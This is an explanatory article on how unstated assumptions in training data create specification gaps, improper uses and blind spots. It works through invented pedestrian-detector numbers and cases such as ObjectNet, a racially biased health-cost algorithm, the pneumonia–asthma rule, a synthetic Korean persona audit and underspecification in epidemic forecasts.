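# Implicit assumptions in training datasets: the specification gaps, improper uses and blind spots they cause, and how to find them before deployment

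## What does a training dataset assume, and what is a specification gap?

A training dataset is a collection of examples that developers use to shape the behaviour of a machine learning system. In ordinary software, a programmer writes out the instructions, such as charging a fee if a balance falls below zero. Nobody has managed to write such instructions for spotting a pedestrian in a photograph, so developers gather photographs with the pedestrians marked by people and run an algorithm that searches for a rule to fit them. The examples replace written instructions, but they also reflect circumstances of their origin that nobody chose to include. If every photograph comes from one city in summer, the dataset does not constrain what the rule does in snow.

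Anyone who relies on that rule assumes, usually without thinking about it, that there will be no snow or that snow makes no difference. The same thing happens with medical risk scores and language models. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026), which examines the later stages of language-model training, argues that many surprising behaviours reflect structure in the training data that developers did not intend to include.

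### Training and the held-out test

In supervised learning, the kind of training most relevant here, each example pairs an input x with a label y. The input might be a photograph and the label the position of each pedestrian in it. The model is a function f with adjustable numbers, often many millions of them. The training algorithm runs f on some examples, computes how far its outputs are from the labels, and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the difference. It repeats this until the outputs fit most of the examples well.

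A large enough model can memorise its training examples, so fitting them proves little. Developers therefore set some examples aside at random, keep them out of training, and measure the model on those. This measurement is called the held-out test. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Hardt (2025) calls splitting the data this way the "one simple trick" that machine learning depends on.

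What does a score on that test tell anyone? Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, separate two quantities. The empirical error is the average error on the n test examples, where ℓ measures how wrong a single prediction is:

R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

The expected error is the average over everything that the same source could ever produce:

R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)]

Developers can measure a model's average performance on test examples, but they want to know its expected performance on the distribution that produced those examples. The first is a valid estimate of the second under three conditions: the test examples are independent of the model, they are drawn independently from the same distribution, and there are enough of them. Much of machine learning relies on this result. But none of the conditions requires the test distribution to match the one the model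 will encounter in use.

In *Engineering problems in machine learning systems*, Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae (2019) write that training and test data for automated driving usually resemble each other because they come from one source. They add that developers either don't know how these data relate to what a car encounters in operation or assume that the two are similar.

Randomly splitting a dataset into training and test sets can hide how well a model handles people unlike those it was trained on. *Datasets*, a chapter of Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook on fairness and machine learning, recounts the history of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. In the original government data, two thousand Census Bureau employees wrote the training digits and five hundred high school students wrote the test digits. The makers of MNIST mixed the two groups and then split the mixture, which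 made scores easier to interpret because both sets now followed the same distribution. It also removed a harder test, which the original split had provided more or less by accident, of whether a model trained only on Census employees' handwriting could read teenagers' handwriting.

### How examples come to act as a specification

A specification states what a system should do, for which inputs and under which conditions. Freiesleben and Zezulka use a distinction between describing a task in words and giving it by examples. "Translate between languages" describes a task in words, and a file of English texts paired with German translations is one way to give it by examples. The description covers any sentence someone might write, but the file contains a finite list, so the result for anything outside that list depends on how training generalises.

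Some safety engineers treat the training data as the detailed specification. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) says that most, if not all, of a learned component's low-level functional requirements come from the training data and the learning parameters. Kuwajima and colleagues propose that developers treat test data as the requirements specification and training data as the design specification. They object that developers currently get both by splitting one dataset, without specifying anything.

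The analogy is limited because a reviewer can read a sentence in a specification and object to it, while a dataset of a hundred thousand photographs doesn't state its assumptions in sentences. The dataset also has no record of the photographs that nobody took.

A *dataset assumption* is something that must be true of the world, the labels or the setting of use for a dataset to teach the intended behaviour. For the pedestrian photographs, one assumption might be that the labellers counted someone in a wheelchair as a pedestrian, or that the cars' cameras will be at the same height as the photographers' were. An assumption is *implicit* when nobody has stated it. Every dataset comes with assumptions, because without them there would be no basis for predicting cases outside the data, as *Datasets* points out. Leaving them unstated causes harm because nobody then checks them.

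Assumptions are easy to leave unstated even when a whole method depends on them. In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026), language models wrote risk-prediction tools for health care, child welfare and employment. One prompt instructed them to train only on people who had received no treatment. That procedure gives the right answer only if, roughly, treated and untreated people with the same recorded features would have fared alike without treatment, and if the data contain untreated people of every relevant kind. Among responses that implemented the procedure properly, 13 of 534 from an initial set of models named any assumption, compared with 95 of 450 from a set of frontier models. These results may not carry over to human analysts, though developers increasingly give this kind of work to language models.

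A *specification gap* is a difference between the behaviour people intend and the behaviour that the written requirements and the training data together determine. An implicit assumption opens such a gap in a simple way. The requirements leave some question open, the examples settle it by default, and the default matches the intention only if the assumption holds. (Sometimes the examples do not settle the question either, and chance details of training decide it, a condition called underspecification.)

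### An invented example

This example and its numbers are invented. A company builds a pedestrian detector for cars. The written requirement is that it find at least 97% of pedestrians. To collect data, the company's test cars save camera images whenever they slow down for a crossing. In those images, 98% of the pedestrians are on or beside the crossing. After training, the detector finds 99% of pedestrians at crossings and 40% of those elsewhere.

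If p is the share of pedestrians who are away from crossings, the overall detection rate is

(1 − p) × 0.99 + p × 0.40

A random split gives the test set the same 2% share of pedestrians away from crossings as the training set, so the detector scores 97.8% on the held-out test and passes. The company then sells it in a city where people cross wherever they like and 20% of pedestrians are away from crossings. The counts for 10,000 pedestrians in each setting are as follows.

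| | Held-out test | City of use |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians at crossings | 9,800 | 8,000 |
| Missed at crossings | 98 | 80 |
| Pedestrians elsewhere | 200 | 2,000 |
| Missed elsewhere | 120 | 1,200 |
| Overall detection rate | 97.8% | 87.2% |

The detector is the same in both columns, and the test is sound. It meets all three of the conditions above and correctly estimates performance on more data from the same cars. But it barely measures how well the detector finds people away from crossings. A detector that missed every one of them would still score 97.0% and pass. A rival version that found 99.5% of pedestrians at crossings and 30% elsewhere would score 98.1% on the test and 85.6% in the city, so a company that chose between the two by test score would end up with the more dangerous one.

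The detector's average performance would have held up in the city if people there crossed almost only at crossings, or if people elsewhere looked enough like people at crossings for the detector to recognize them. In the first case, it would still have missed most of the few people who cross elsewhere. Both assumptions were false, and nobody had written either down.

The specification gap is the difference between what the company wanted, which was to find pedestrians anywhere on the road, and what its requirement and images together produced. The specification lacks a minimum detection rate for pedestrians away from crossings. It also lacks a data requirement, which is a checkable statement of what the dataset must contain, calling for enough of these pedestrians to train and test on. Such omissions are fairly common. In *Causal Models in Requirement Specifications for Machine Learning*,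 Heyn, Mao and colleagues (2025) observe that assumptions about the operating context often stay implicit in the choice of training dataset.

Selling the detector in that city is an *improper use*, which means using a dataset or model for a population, question or setting where its assumptions do not hold, whether or not anyone knows it. *The Gold in Bias* (2026) uses a related term, "use-case bias", for the harm that arises when people deploy a system for something other than the use its developers designed, trained or tested it for. Improper use is broader because it depends only on whether the assumptions hold. Selling the detector in that city would be improper even if the company had planned to do so from the start.

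Pedestrians away from crossings are also a *blind spot*, meaning a coherent group of inputs on which a model fails and which its developers have not noticed. The 98 pedestrians whom the detector missed at crossings may have nothing in common, so they do not necessarily form such a group. In the test before the sale, 120 of the 218 misses were pedestrians away from crossings, who made up only a fiftieth of all the pedestrians. An average does not show this pattern, and nobody could sort the misses by location because nobody had recorded where each pedestrian stood. If an engineer eventually sorts them and notices the pattern, it will no longer be a blind spot, but the detector will still miss the same pedestrians.

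The invented case is simpler than real ones but plausible. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) illustrates its method with a requirement that a component identify pedestrians "on or close to the crossing" when the car is 50 metres away. The requirement is sensible for that component, and a team that gathered data to match it would end up with something like the invented dataset. The data would do no harm until another team reused it for the rest of the street, where people may also cross. *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2026) describes a road beside a school at the end of the school day, where children may cross between parked vehicles.

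### The semantic gap

Safety engineers have an older term, the *semantic gap*, for a closely related problem. In *Mind the Gaps*, Burton, Habli and colleagues (2019) define it as the difference between a system's intended and specified functionality. It appears when people's intentions, which are partly implicit and ambiguous, cover more than the explicit specification from which engineers build.

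One cause of specification gaps is the complexity and unpredictability of the domain in which the system operates. A city street changes continually, and no one can list in advance everything that might happen on it. Another cause is the complexity and unpredictability of the system itself, with its imperfect sensors and learned components. Burton and colleagues describe a classifier that gives an object an 83% probability of being a pedestrian in one video frame and 26% in the next, although a person could not tell the two frames apart. The third cause is the transfer of decisions from people to the system. A human driver knows when to cross a solid line to get around an obstacle, but somebody has to specify that judgement for a system that replaces the driver.

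Their medical example is AI Clinician, an advisory system that recommends doses of fluid and of vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) for intensive-care patients with sepsis. It uses 48 variables from the electronic record to assign the patient to one of 750 states, ignoring the patient's earlier history. Doctors want to cure the patient, and the formal version of that aim is to choose actions with a high predicted probability of moving the patient to a higher-scoring state. Some fluid losses never enter the electronic record, so the system might recommend more fluid for a patient whom a doctor at the bedside could see was already waterlogged. The dataset assumption here is that the record contains everything that matters for the dose.

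The semantic gap is the difference between what people intend and the explicit specification, while the specification gap is the difference between what they intend and what the requirements and training data together determine. One can be large while the other is small. "Find pedestrians" is a very incomplete specification, yet a rich enough dataset might supply most of what it leaves out. Conversely, the invented company could have written "anywhere on the road" into its requirement and closed the semantic gap on that point. The same images would still have produced the same detector, because the training algorithm learns only from the examples. Burton and colleagues recognise this second possibility, arguing that machine learning moves the difficulty from writing a specification to demonstrating that the learned behaviour meets the intent.

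Their three causes also explain some gaps better than others. They show why a complete specification of city driving may be impossible, but they seem unnecessary to explain the invented company's gap, which one more line in its requirements would have closed. But location is one of countless attributes of a street scene, and the missing line looks obvious mainly to someone who has already seen the failure. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) explains that ISO 21448, an international standard on the safety of driving functions, allows for the same problem under the name "insufficiency of specification".

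### Data errors and accepted limits

An implicit assumption is different from a mistake in the data. If someone has labelled a postbox as a pedestrian, a careful person can find the mistake by looking at that image. *Ensuring Dataset Quality for Machine Learning Certification* (2020) calls for developers to validate every input-output pair against the specification, and lists completeness and representativeness as further requirements on the dataset. The invented dataset could pass the first check. Its weakness is a mismatch between the whole collection and the city of use, which no single image reveals. Some cases are borderline, such as when labellers consistently leave out anyone in a wheelchair. If the specification says that wheelchair users count as pedestrians, the labels are wrong. If it does not mention them, the labels follow the labellers' own rule, and that rule is an implicit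 assumption.

A limitation that developers know about and accept is a separate case. Makers of automated vehicles restrict some of them to mapped urban areas or to certain stretches of highway in limited weather, and Burton and colleagues note that this reduces the intended function. If the invented company had sold its detector for use only at crossings, the detector would have been just as poor elsewhere, but buyers would have known about the limitation. However, *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* argues that confining a safety claim to declared operating conditions is inadequate for an autonomous vehicle, because someone or something, by default the vehicle itself, must also keep it within those conditions.

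TIMIT, a collection of recorded American English from the late 1980s, had unusually frank documentation. According to *Datasets*, it listed the sex, race and dialect region of the 630 speakers, of whom 578 were white and 70% were men. It also disclosed that a few people with foreign accents had been recorded but were not included on the disc. Early speech recognition models still had significant demographic and racial biases in their performance.

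## How do assumptions enter a dataset without anyone stating them?

The makers of TIMIT could describe their speakers because they had recorded them themselves. Many later teams collected whatever data they could find on the web and paid crowdworkers, people who do small tasks online, to label it. Paullada, Raji and colleagues (2021) survey this change in *Data and its (dis)contents* and quote one data scientist's account of it, "if it is available to us, we ingest it." They argue that such practices hide the human judgements behind a dataset, which anyone would need to know to decide whether the data suit a particular use.

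Assumptions can enter a dataset when people select what to record, when they choose a measurement to serve as the label, when the records reflect what people were already doing, or when someone generates artificial records from a simplified model. Several of these can affect the same dataset. A hospital database, for instance, covers only people who came to the hospital, describes their health through bills and diagnoses, and reflects the treatment they received.

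### Selection

Anyone who trains a model on collected examples assumes that the collection did not favour some kinds of input over others, or that any favouring makes no difference. If x is an input, such as a photograph of a chair, then

P(x | collected) = P(collected | x) × P(x) / P(collected)

The left-hand side is the *training distribution*, the process that produced the training examples, treated as a probability distribution. In use, the model's inputs come from P(x). The two match only if every kind of input was equally likely to be collected when it occurred. The hypothetical pedestrian-detector company broke this condition because its cars saved images only when they slowed down for a crossing.

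The distortion can be large even when nobody intends it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one in ten views of a chair in someone's home is from an odd angle, and that people are a tenth as likely to photograph and share those views as ordinary ones. Odd angles then make up 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.9), or about 1.1%, of the shared photographs.

ImageNet, a very large set of labelled photographs from the web, was the main benchmark for object recognition through the 2010s. *ObjectNet* (Barbu, Mayo et al., 2019) points out that collections like it consist of pictures people wanted to share online. So chairs in these pictures tend to stand upright in ordinary rooms, and few lie on their side in a bathroom.

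To find out how much this mattered, they built a test set, also called ObjectNet, by a different process. Workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, photographed objects in their own homes. A program told each worker which object to photograph and which of four rooms, 50 rotations and three viewpoints to use. It drew these settings at random. An animated box on the phone's screen showed the pose, because a picture of a real chair might have steered workers towards chairs of that type. The team received 95,824 photographs from 5,982 workers and kept 50,000, covering 313 kinds of object.

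Random settings remove most of the link between an object and its usual pose or room, but some selection remains. The team left out objects that were too big to move, fixed to a wall or dangerous, and some objects were harder than others to balance in odd positions.

Six recognition models from 2012 to 2018, all trained on ImageNet, then labelled the photographs. On the 113 kinds of object that appear in both collections, their accuracy was 40–45 percentage points lower than on ImageNet. ResNet-152 named 29% of the objects correctly with its first guess. In a preliminary check, seven people were about 95% accurate.

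It is less clear how much of the drop comes from pose and setting. Barbu and colleagues compared the best and worst conditions and found a gap of 15 points for backgrounds, 20 for rotations and 15 for viewpoints. When they kept only the better conditions, accuracy mostly returned to its ImageNet level. But they ranked the conditions separately for each kind of object before averaging, so some conditions will rank highest by luck. With roughly 40 photographs per object and background, chance alone could produce a gap of ten points or more between the best and worst of four backgrounds.

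*ObjectNet Dataset* (2020) raises a different objection, that Barbu and colleagues should have run the models on the part of each picture containing the object to be named instead of on whole scenes with several objects. Objects in such scenes are often smaller than in ordinary recognition datasets, so clutter and size probably account for some of the drop. But pictures from ImageNet's sources also differ in clutter and size from pictures taken in someone's kitchen, so the objection changes which assumption failed more than whether one did.

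The models also had trouble learning from ObjectNet's own pictures. Barbu and colleagues made a one-time exception to their rule against training on the set and retrained the last layer of ResNet-152. Accuracy rose from 29% to 39% with eight pictures of each shared object, and to 50% with 64. An earlier survey of eleven other datasets had found an average gain of about 37 points from eight pictures per category. Most datasets apparently have regularities that a model can learn from a handful of examples, and random settings remove many of these regularities.

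The gap between ImageNet and ObjectNet scores, which showed no sign of closing in 2019, has since closed for the best models. *Perception Encoder* (Bolya, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that its largest model scored 88.2% on the 113 kinds of object that ObjectNet shares with ImageNet, and 85.4% on ImageNet itself. The two scores are not strictly comparable because the ImageNet test has many more labels to choose from. The model learned from 5.4 billion images with accompanying text and then from 22 million videos, so its training data were far broader than ImageNet as well as larger. The training method also mattered. In an experiment with a smaller model, random cropping, brightness changes and mirror images raised accuracy on ObjectNet by 2.4 points without any new photographs.

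Researchers also introduced selection in how they used ObjectNet. They usually test models on only the 113 object types it shares with ImageNet. Bolya and colleagues observe that this favors models that do well on ImageNet's categories. On all 313 types, their largest model scores 79.0% and their smallest drops from 71.9% to 58.3%, partly because there are more labels to choose from.

The largest model scores only 62.3% on Dollar Street, a set of images from under-represented populations, even though the test has just 58 categories. The labels may be harder in other ways, but the result fits what Paullada and colleagues report, that images in object recognition datasets come overwhelmingly from Western countries.

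### Measurement

A label is usually something that was convenient to record. Developers who train on it assume it equals the quantity they care about, or at least ranks cases in the same order. A *proxy label* is a recorded quantity used in place of the intended one.

Even ImageNet's labels are proxies to some extent. Each photograph has a single label, and Paullada and colleagues describe research showing that crowdworkers largely settled that label by confirming that the named object was visible somewhere in the picture. The label can therefore name something half hidden in the background. (People can also disagree about the right label, a problem that becomes central when raters compare the answers of language models.)

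The best-known case is in *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019), which examined a commercial program that American hospitals used to find patients for extra help, such as additional nursing attention and appointments. The hospitals wanted to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but the developers had trained the program to predict how much each patient would cost in the coming year, because costs are easy to obtain from insurance claims and sick people generally cost more.

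If H is a patient's need and a is the amount the health system spends per unit of need, the recorded cost is

C = a × H

Ranking patients by C gives the same order as ranking them by H only if a is roughly equal for everyone. But a differed by race. Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including poorer patients' difficulty in reaching care and differences in how doctors treat Black and white patients.

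The researchers had the algorithm's scores for nearly 50,000 patients at one large hospital, along with those patients' medical records, which outsiders rarely get. They compared the health of Black and white patients with the same score. Near the cut-off for automatic referral to the care programme, at the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had 26% more chronic conditions than white patients. Yet the algorithm predicted costs about equally accurately for both groups, so a held-out test of cost prediction would have found almost nothing wrong. The developers had left race out of the inputs, but that did not prevent the disparity.

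The researchers then trained new models on the same hospital's data and changed only the label. Black patients made up 14.1% of those the cost model placed in the top 3%, compared with 26.7% when the label was the number of active chronic conditions.

Accounts of the study often cite a larger pair of numbers, 17.7% and 46.5%, which measure something different. To get the 46.5%, the researchers took the commercial program's own list and repeatedly replaced a healthier white patient above the cut-off with a sicker Black patient below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The 46.5% is therefore the figure for a hypothetical list with that disparity removed, which no retrained model produced.

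A count of chronic conditions is also a proxy. It includes only conditions that a clinician has diagnosed, so people who rarely see a doctor will look healthier than they are. The count is probably closer to need than cost is, but comparing the two cannot measure how much need both miss.

Cost is a good label for some purposes. An insurer setting next year's budget wants to predict cost, so the dataset's assumption holds by definition for that use. The specification gap appeared because "patients with the greatest needs" and "patients who will cost the most" sounded similar enough for one to stand for the other.

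### Existing practice

Some labels mislead even though they accurately record the right quantity. Whether a patient died, for example, is hardly a proxy for anything, but it depends partly on how doctors treated the patient. A developer who uses this label to decide how doctors should treat future patients assumes that past treatment did not affect which patients died.

If Y is the outcome, x describes the patient and a stands for a treatment, the average outcome in the records is

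E[Y | x] = Σₐ P(a | x) × E[Y | x, a]

Here P(a | x) is how often doctors gave treatment a to patients like x. A model trained on the records learns the whole sum, but someone deciding whether a patient can safely go home needs to know what would happen if they did.

Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, recount how this went wrong in a project of the mid-1990s. Researchers wanted to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks made the best predictions. Their AUC was 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler statistical method. (The AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor.)

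Some of the researchers had used the same data to train another kind of model, which produced rules people could read. One rule was that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia.

Doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, and they could explain why the rule linked it to a lower risk of death. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with a history of asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Suppose, for illustration, that 20% of patients with asthma would die under ordinary care and 5% under intensive care, and that 90% get intensive care. Their recorded death rate is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 20% = 6.5%. If 10% of other patients die, nearly all of them under ordinary care, asthma appears to lower the risk of death.

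The rule was true of the data, and it would have held up on a held-out test set because those patients had been treated at the same hospitals. A manager who only wanted to forecast deaths under current practice could have relied on it. But a hospital that used it to send people with asthma home would have ended the treatment that made the rule true.

The project's members decided not to use the neural networks on patients. They could have corrected for asthma, but they had learned about that problem only from the readable rules, and the networks might have picked up other patterns like it that nobody could see. They chose the less accurate logistic regression instead.

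Caruana and colleagues later trained a model that calculates its score by adding separate terms, one for each variable and some for pairs of variables, so people can plot and inspect every term. Asthma again appeared to lower the risk, and so did a history of chest pain, which also tends to get patients seen quickly. The plots make such patterns visible, but a doctor still has to recognise which of them come from treatment. Doctors are likely to question a result as odd as the asthma rule, but they may overlook a treatment effect that only halves the apparent danger of a condition, because the result can look plausible.

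Restricting the data to untreated patients, as in the prompt from *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, might not solve the problem, because the few patients with asthma who didn't get intensive care may have had asthma too mild to worry anyone.

Clinical practice also determines which entries are missing from a health record. A blank blood test result may mean that the doctor saw no reason to order the test, that the patient could not afford it or left before anyone drew blood, or that another hospital did the test and kept the result. Filling in the blank with an average or a normal value usually means assuming that the patient's condition did not affect whether the test was done. In the pneumonia data, most patients have a value of zero for blood urea nitrogen, a measure related to kidney function. Caruana and colleagues explain that zero often meant nobody had measured it or staff had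 assumed it was normal.

Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in Electronic Health Record Data Due to Processes Within the Healthcare System*, measured how informative the decision to order a test can be, using records of 272 common laboratory tests from 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals. For 233 of the tests, whether a doctor had ordered the test was associated with the patient's chance of being alive three years later, regardless of the result. They could compare the timing of a test with its result for 174 of the tests, and the timing predicted survival better for 118 of them.

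In medical records, the presence of a test result often reflects a doctor's concern about the patient, and a model can learn to use this signal. This improves its predictions as long as doctors keep ordering tests for the same reasons. If a hospital starts giving everyone a standard panel of tests on arrival, the presence of a result no longer reflects concern, but the model cannot detect the change.

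### Construction

Synthetic data, which a program generates instead of recording, might seem to avoid these difficulties because the developers decide what goes in. But they have to decide how the attributes of each record fit together, and they rarely have statistics for every combination. The simplest solution is to treat two attributes A and B as independent:

P(a, b) = P(a) × P(b)

If attributes are assigned independently, each one can match official statistics perfectly while the combinations are wrong. In a population that is half women, for example, assigning sex and occupation independently would make half of the lorry drivers women.

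NVIDIA released Nemotron-Personas-Korea, a dataset of one million invented Korean adults, in April 2026. Each persona has structured fields (such as age, sex, province, degree subject and occupation) and several passages of descriptive text. NVIDIA offers such data for training language models, and some researchers use synthetic personas in place of survey respondents.

Bae (2026), in *Marginal Alignment Does Not Guarantee Joint-Distribution Fidelity*, audited the dataset against Korean official sources. NVIDIA wrote on the dataset's card, the page describing it, that sex, income, education and degree subject influence occupation independently, without interactions. Bae used this statement to choose combinations of fields that might be wrong, and added two that he expected to be right as a check on the method.

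For most combinations he used Cramér's V to measure how strongly the attributes are linked. It is 0 when two attributes are unrelated and 1 when one fully determines the other. He divided the personas' value by the reference data's value and flagged any ratio below 0.7, a threshold he describes as a rule of thumb. For military service and names he had no suitable official table, so he built the reference values from known rules and rates, which makes those comparisons rougher.

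| Combination | V, personas | V, reference | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex and occupation | 0.209 | 0.362 | Too many women in jobs that men dominate |
| Degree subject and occupation | 0.080 | 0.236 | Subject hardly affects the job |
| Sex, age and military service | 0.080 | 0.224 | Almost no young conscripts |
| Sex, age and being in the labour force | 0.420 | 0.386 | Passes, but off by up to 16 points in some age groups |
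| Birth year, sex and first name | 0.205 | 0.183 | Passes |
| Sex and marital status | 0.192 | 0.168 | Passes, within 3 points |

Single attributes in the personas mostly match the official figures well. Each province's share of personas differs from its official share by 0.06 percentage points on average, though the share of people with bachelor's degrees is 7.1 points too high. Combinations of attributes match less well. Women make up 9.7% of plant and machine operators in the official figures but 29.3% in the personas. In a survey of recent graduates, 18.1% of those with engineering, manufacturing or construction degrees worked in such jobs, compared with 3.3% of arts and humanities graduates. Among the personas, the figures are 3.8% and 2.8%, so a persona's field of study barely predicts whether they do this kind of work.

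South Korea conscripts young men, and Bae estimates that 26–29% of men aged 19 to 22 are on active duty at any time. Only 1.1% of the male personas aged 19 to 25 are on active duty, and the share is higher among male personas in their early thirties.

The formal flag for sex and occupation depends on how Bae sorted more than two thousand free-text job titles into official categories. When he replaced his automatic rules with his own review of 757 titles, the ratio rose from 0.58 to between 0.71 and 0.73, just above the threshold. The figure for women in plant and machine jobs is firmer, since it barely changed.

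The graduate survey covers people 18 to 20 months after they finished university, while the personas are aged 19 to 99. But limiting the comparison to personas aged 23 to 26 with four-year degrees did not shrink the engineering gap. The personas' names and marital status matched official statistics, which shows that the method does not flag everything, but NVIDIA may have drawn those fields directly from the same statistics.

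The audit does not show that the assumption on the card caused the discrepancies. "Independently" most naturally means that each factor has its own full effect on occupation and that the effects simply combine:

P(job | sex, subject) ∝ P(job | sex) × P(job | subject) / P(job)

A dataset built this way could miss that women with engineering degrees choose different jobs from men with the same degrees, but it should keep most of the links between sex and occupation and between degree subject and occupation. The personas have lost much of both links, though the share of women still varies considerably from one kind of job to another. Bae says the cause could be deliberate design, the tendencies of the language model NVIDIA used, or the default settings of its software, and that outsiders cannot tell which.

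This case is also unusual because the developer had stated an assumption. NVIDIA's *Nemotron Personas Dataset for locale*, the card for an extended edition, attributes the simplification to the limits of public data and of the statistical model. It gives the combined effect of sex and degree subject as an example of what the data leave out. NVIDIA's card for the Japanese edition states a stronger assumption, that occupation is independent of education once prefecture and sex are known.

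But users may never realize that such a sentence applies to their own work. Hugging Face's *How to Ground a Korean AI Agent in Real Demographics*, a tutorial for building software agents from the personas, invites readers to filter by occupation, region, age or "any combination of fields". Anyone who combines fields relies on relationships between attributes that the statistics for single attributes do not verify.

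Bae also simulated a careless user by training a simple model on the personas to predict occupation from sex, age and education. On personas held out from training, the predicted mix of occupations was almost perfect, with a total variation distance of 0.001 (the share of people who would have to change occupation for the two mixes to match). On 816 employed people from a real Korean survey, the distance was 0.159 and the model's accuracy was 11.5 percentage points lower.

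### What more data of the same kind can fix

If a developer notices that a model does badly somewhere, the obvious remedy is to collect more data. When the new data come from the same process as the old, the error in anything estimated from them has two parts:

estimate − truth = (source − truth) + sampling error

Sampling error typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√n as the number of examples n grows, but the difference between the source and the truth does not shrink. With enough data, a developer gets a very precise estimate of whatever the collection process happened to measure. More data alone won't solve any of the four problems, though they need different solutions.

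If NVIDIA generated ten million more personas with the same program, about 3.8% of the engineering graduates would still operate plant and machinery. The missing information is in surveys and official tables that count people by both degree subject and occupation. A larger synthetic dataset cannot replace such a table where none exists, which NVIDIA notes is the case for gender as distinct from sex.

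In the health-cost study, Obermeyer and colleagues fixed the problem by training on the same patients with a different label. Training on ten times as many insurance claims with the original label would have predicted spending more accurately, and would therefore have reproduced the difference in spending between Black and white patients more closely.

A larger collection can help most with the selection route. If 2% of the pedestrians in the invented company's images are away from crossings, a collection of a million pedestrians contains 20,000 of them, which may be enough for a model to learn from. The overall test score would still barely reflect whether the model had learned to detect them. But if the cars never save images in snow, P(collected | x) is zero for snow, and collecting more images the same way will not add any snow scenes.

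When the chance of collection is small but known, a statistician can compensate by weighting each example by 1/P(collected | x), but that probability has to come from outside the dataset.

Repeating a collection process may not produce the same kind of data. Paullada and colleagues describe an attempt to rebuild ImageNet by following its documented procedure, with images from the same period. The new dataset had a different distribution, largely because of how much agreement its makers required among the people labelling the images. The original documentation gave no indication that this threshold mattered so much.

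Assumptions that enter through existing practice are the hardest to correct. If hospitals send pneumonia patients with asthma to intensive care, another hundred thousand records from those hospitals would only show again that these patients seldom die. The useful records would come from similar patients who received different treatment for reasons unrelated to their risk, as in a randomised trial or at a hospital with another admission policy. Such records are likely to stay rare for asthma and pneumonia, because doctors have good reason to give these patients intensive care.

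## Why does a good test score not settle what a model has learned?

The rule that pneumonia patients with asthma seldom die would have passed a held-out test. That pattern was in the records, and a model had to learn it to predict deaths as well as possible. In many other datasets, though, several different rules fit the examples equally well. They all get the same held-out score, so the score can't show which one the model has learned.

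In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) described this problem formally and looked for it in models of images, text, medical records and genes.

### Models with equal scores

The *risk* of a model f is its expected error R(f), which a held-out test estimates. The training algorithm searches a class of possible models, F, for one with low risk. Usually many members of F come so close to the lowest achievable risk that no realistic test could separate them. D'Amour and colleagues write F* for this set of near-equals. If ε is a difference too small to matter, then

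F* = {f in F : R(f) ≤ lowest risk in F + ε}

A training procedure is *underspecified* if it could return many different members of F*. This is harmless if they all behave alike on the inputs that matter in use. If they don't, the held-out test gives no reason to prefer any one of them, and incidental details of training, such as the random seed, decide which model people get. The seed is a number from which the program generates its random choices, such as the model's starting values and the order of the examples.

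Some failures in use don't come from underspecification. D'Amour and colleagues cite a classifier of skin lesions that relied heavily on surgical ink that doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The doctors may have known things that the photographs didn't show, so the ink carried real information, and a model had to use it to reach the lowest expected loss. They call this a *structural failure*, and the asthma rule is another example. Retraining on the same data would produce the same defect.

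Now suppose that every pedestrian in the invented company's images had been on a crossing. A detector that recognised people by their shape could have had the same risk as one that also required white stripes under them. The detector the company wanted would have been in F*, but nothing in the images would have favoured it over the other. This problem is called underspecification. In this case, the company could have chosen the better detector without lowering its test score, if it had known to look for it.

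D'Amour and colleagues test for underspecification by training a model several times and changing only something arbitrary, such as the seed. If the copies score equally on the held-out test but differently elsewhere, the training procedure is underspecified. If the data instead force a defect on every good model, all the copies should have it to about the same degree.

### One early epidemic, two forecasts

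Their simplest example involves no neural network. Epidemiologists often forecast an epidemic by dividing a population of size N into people who are susceptible (S), infected (I) and recovered (R):

dS/dt = −β(I/N)S

dI/dt = β(I/N)S − I/D

dR/dt = I/D

Here β is the rate at which infected people transmit the disease and D is the average number of days someone stays infectious. D'Amour and colleagues simulated an epidemic that followed these equations exactly, then estimated β and D from its early infections.

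Early on, almost everyone is susceptible, so S/N is close to 1 and the second equation becomes

dI/dt ≈ (β − 1/D) × I

Infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, and the early counts determine only that difference. If β = 0.3 and D = 5, the rate is 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 a day. If β = 0.15 and D = 20, it is 0.15 − 0.05, which is also 0.1. In both cases, infections double about every seven days.

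The two epidemics later part ways. To find the peak, write s = S/N and i = I/N and divide the second equation by the first:

di/ds = −1 + 1/(βD × s)

Starting from s near 1 and i near 0, this integrates to i = 1 − s + ln(s)/(βD). Infections stop rising when s falls to 1/(βD), so

peak share = 1 − (1 + ln βD)/(βD)

| | Short infectious period | Long infectious period |
|---|---|---|
| β | 0.3 | 0.15 |
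| D | 5 days | 20 days |
| Early growth, β − 1/D | 0.1 a day | 0.1 a day |
| βD | 1.5 | 3 |
| Share infected at the peak | 6.3% | 30.0% |
| In a city of one million | 63,000 | 300,000 |

Someone planning hospital beds needs to know which column is right. Testing on held-out early days would not show this, because both pairs of values predict those days equally well. Later days would show it, but by then the city has less time to use the forecast.

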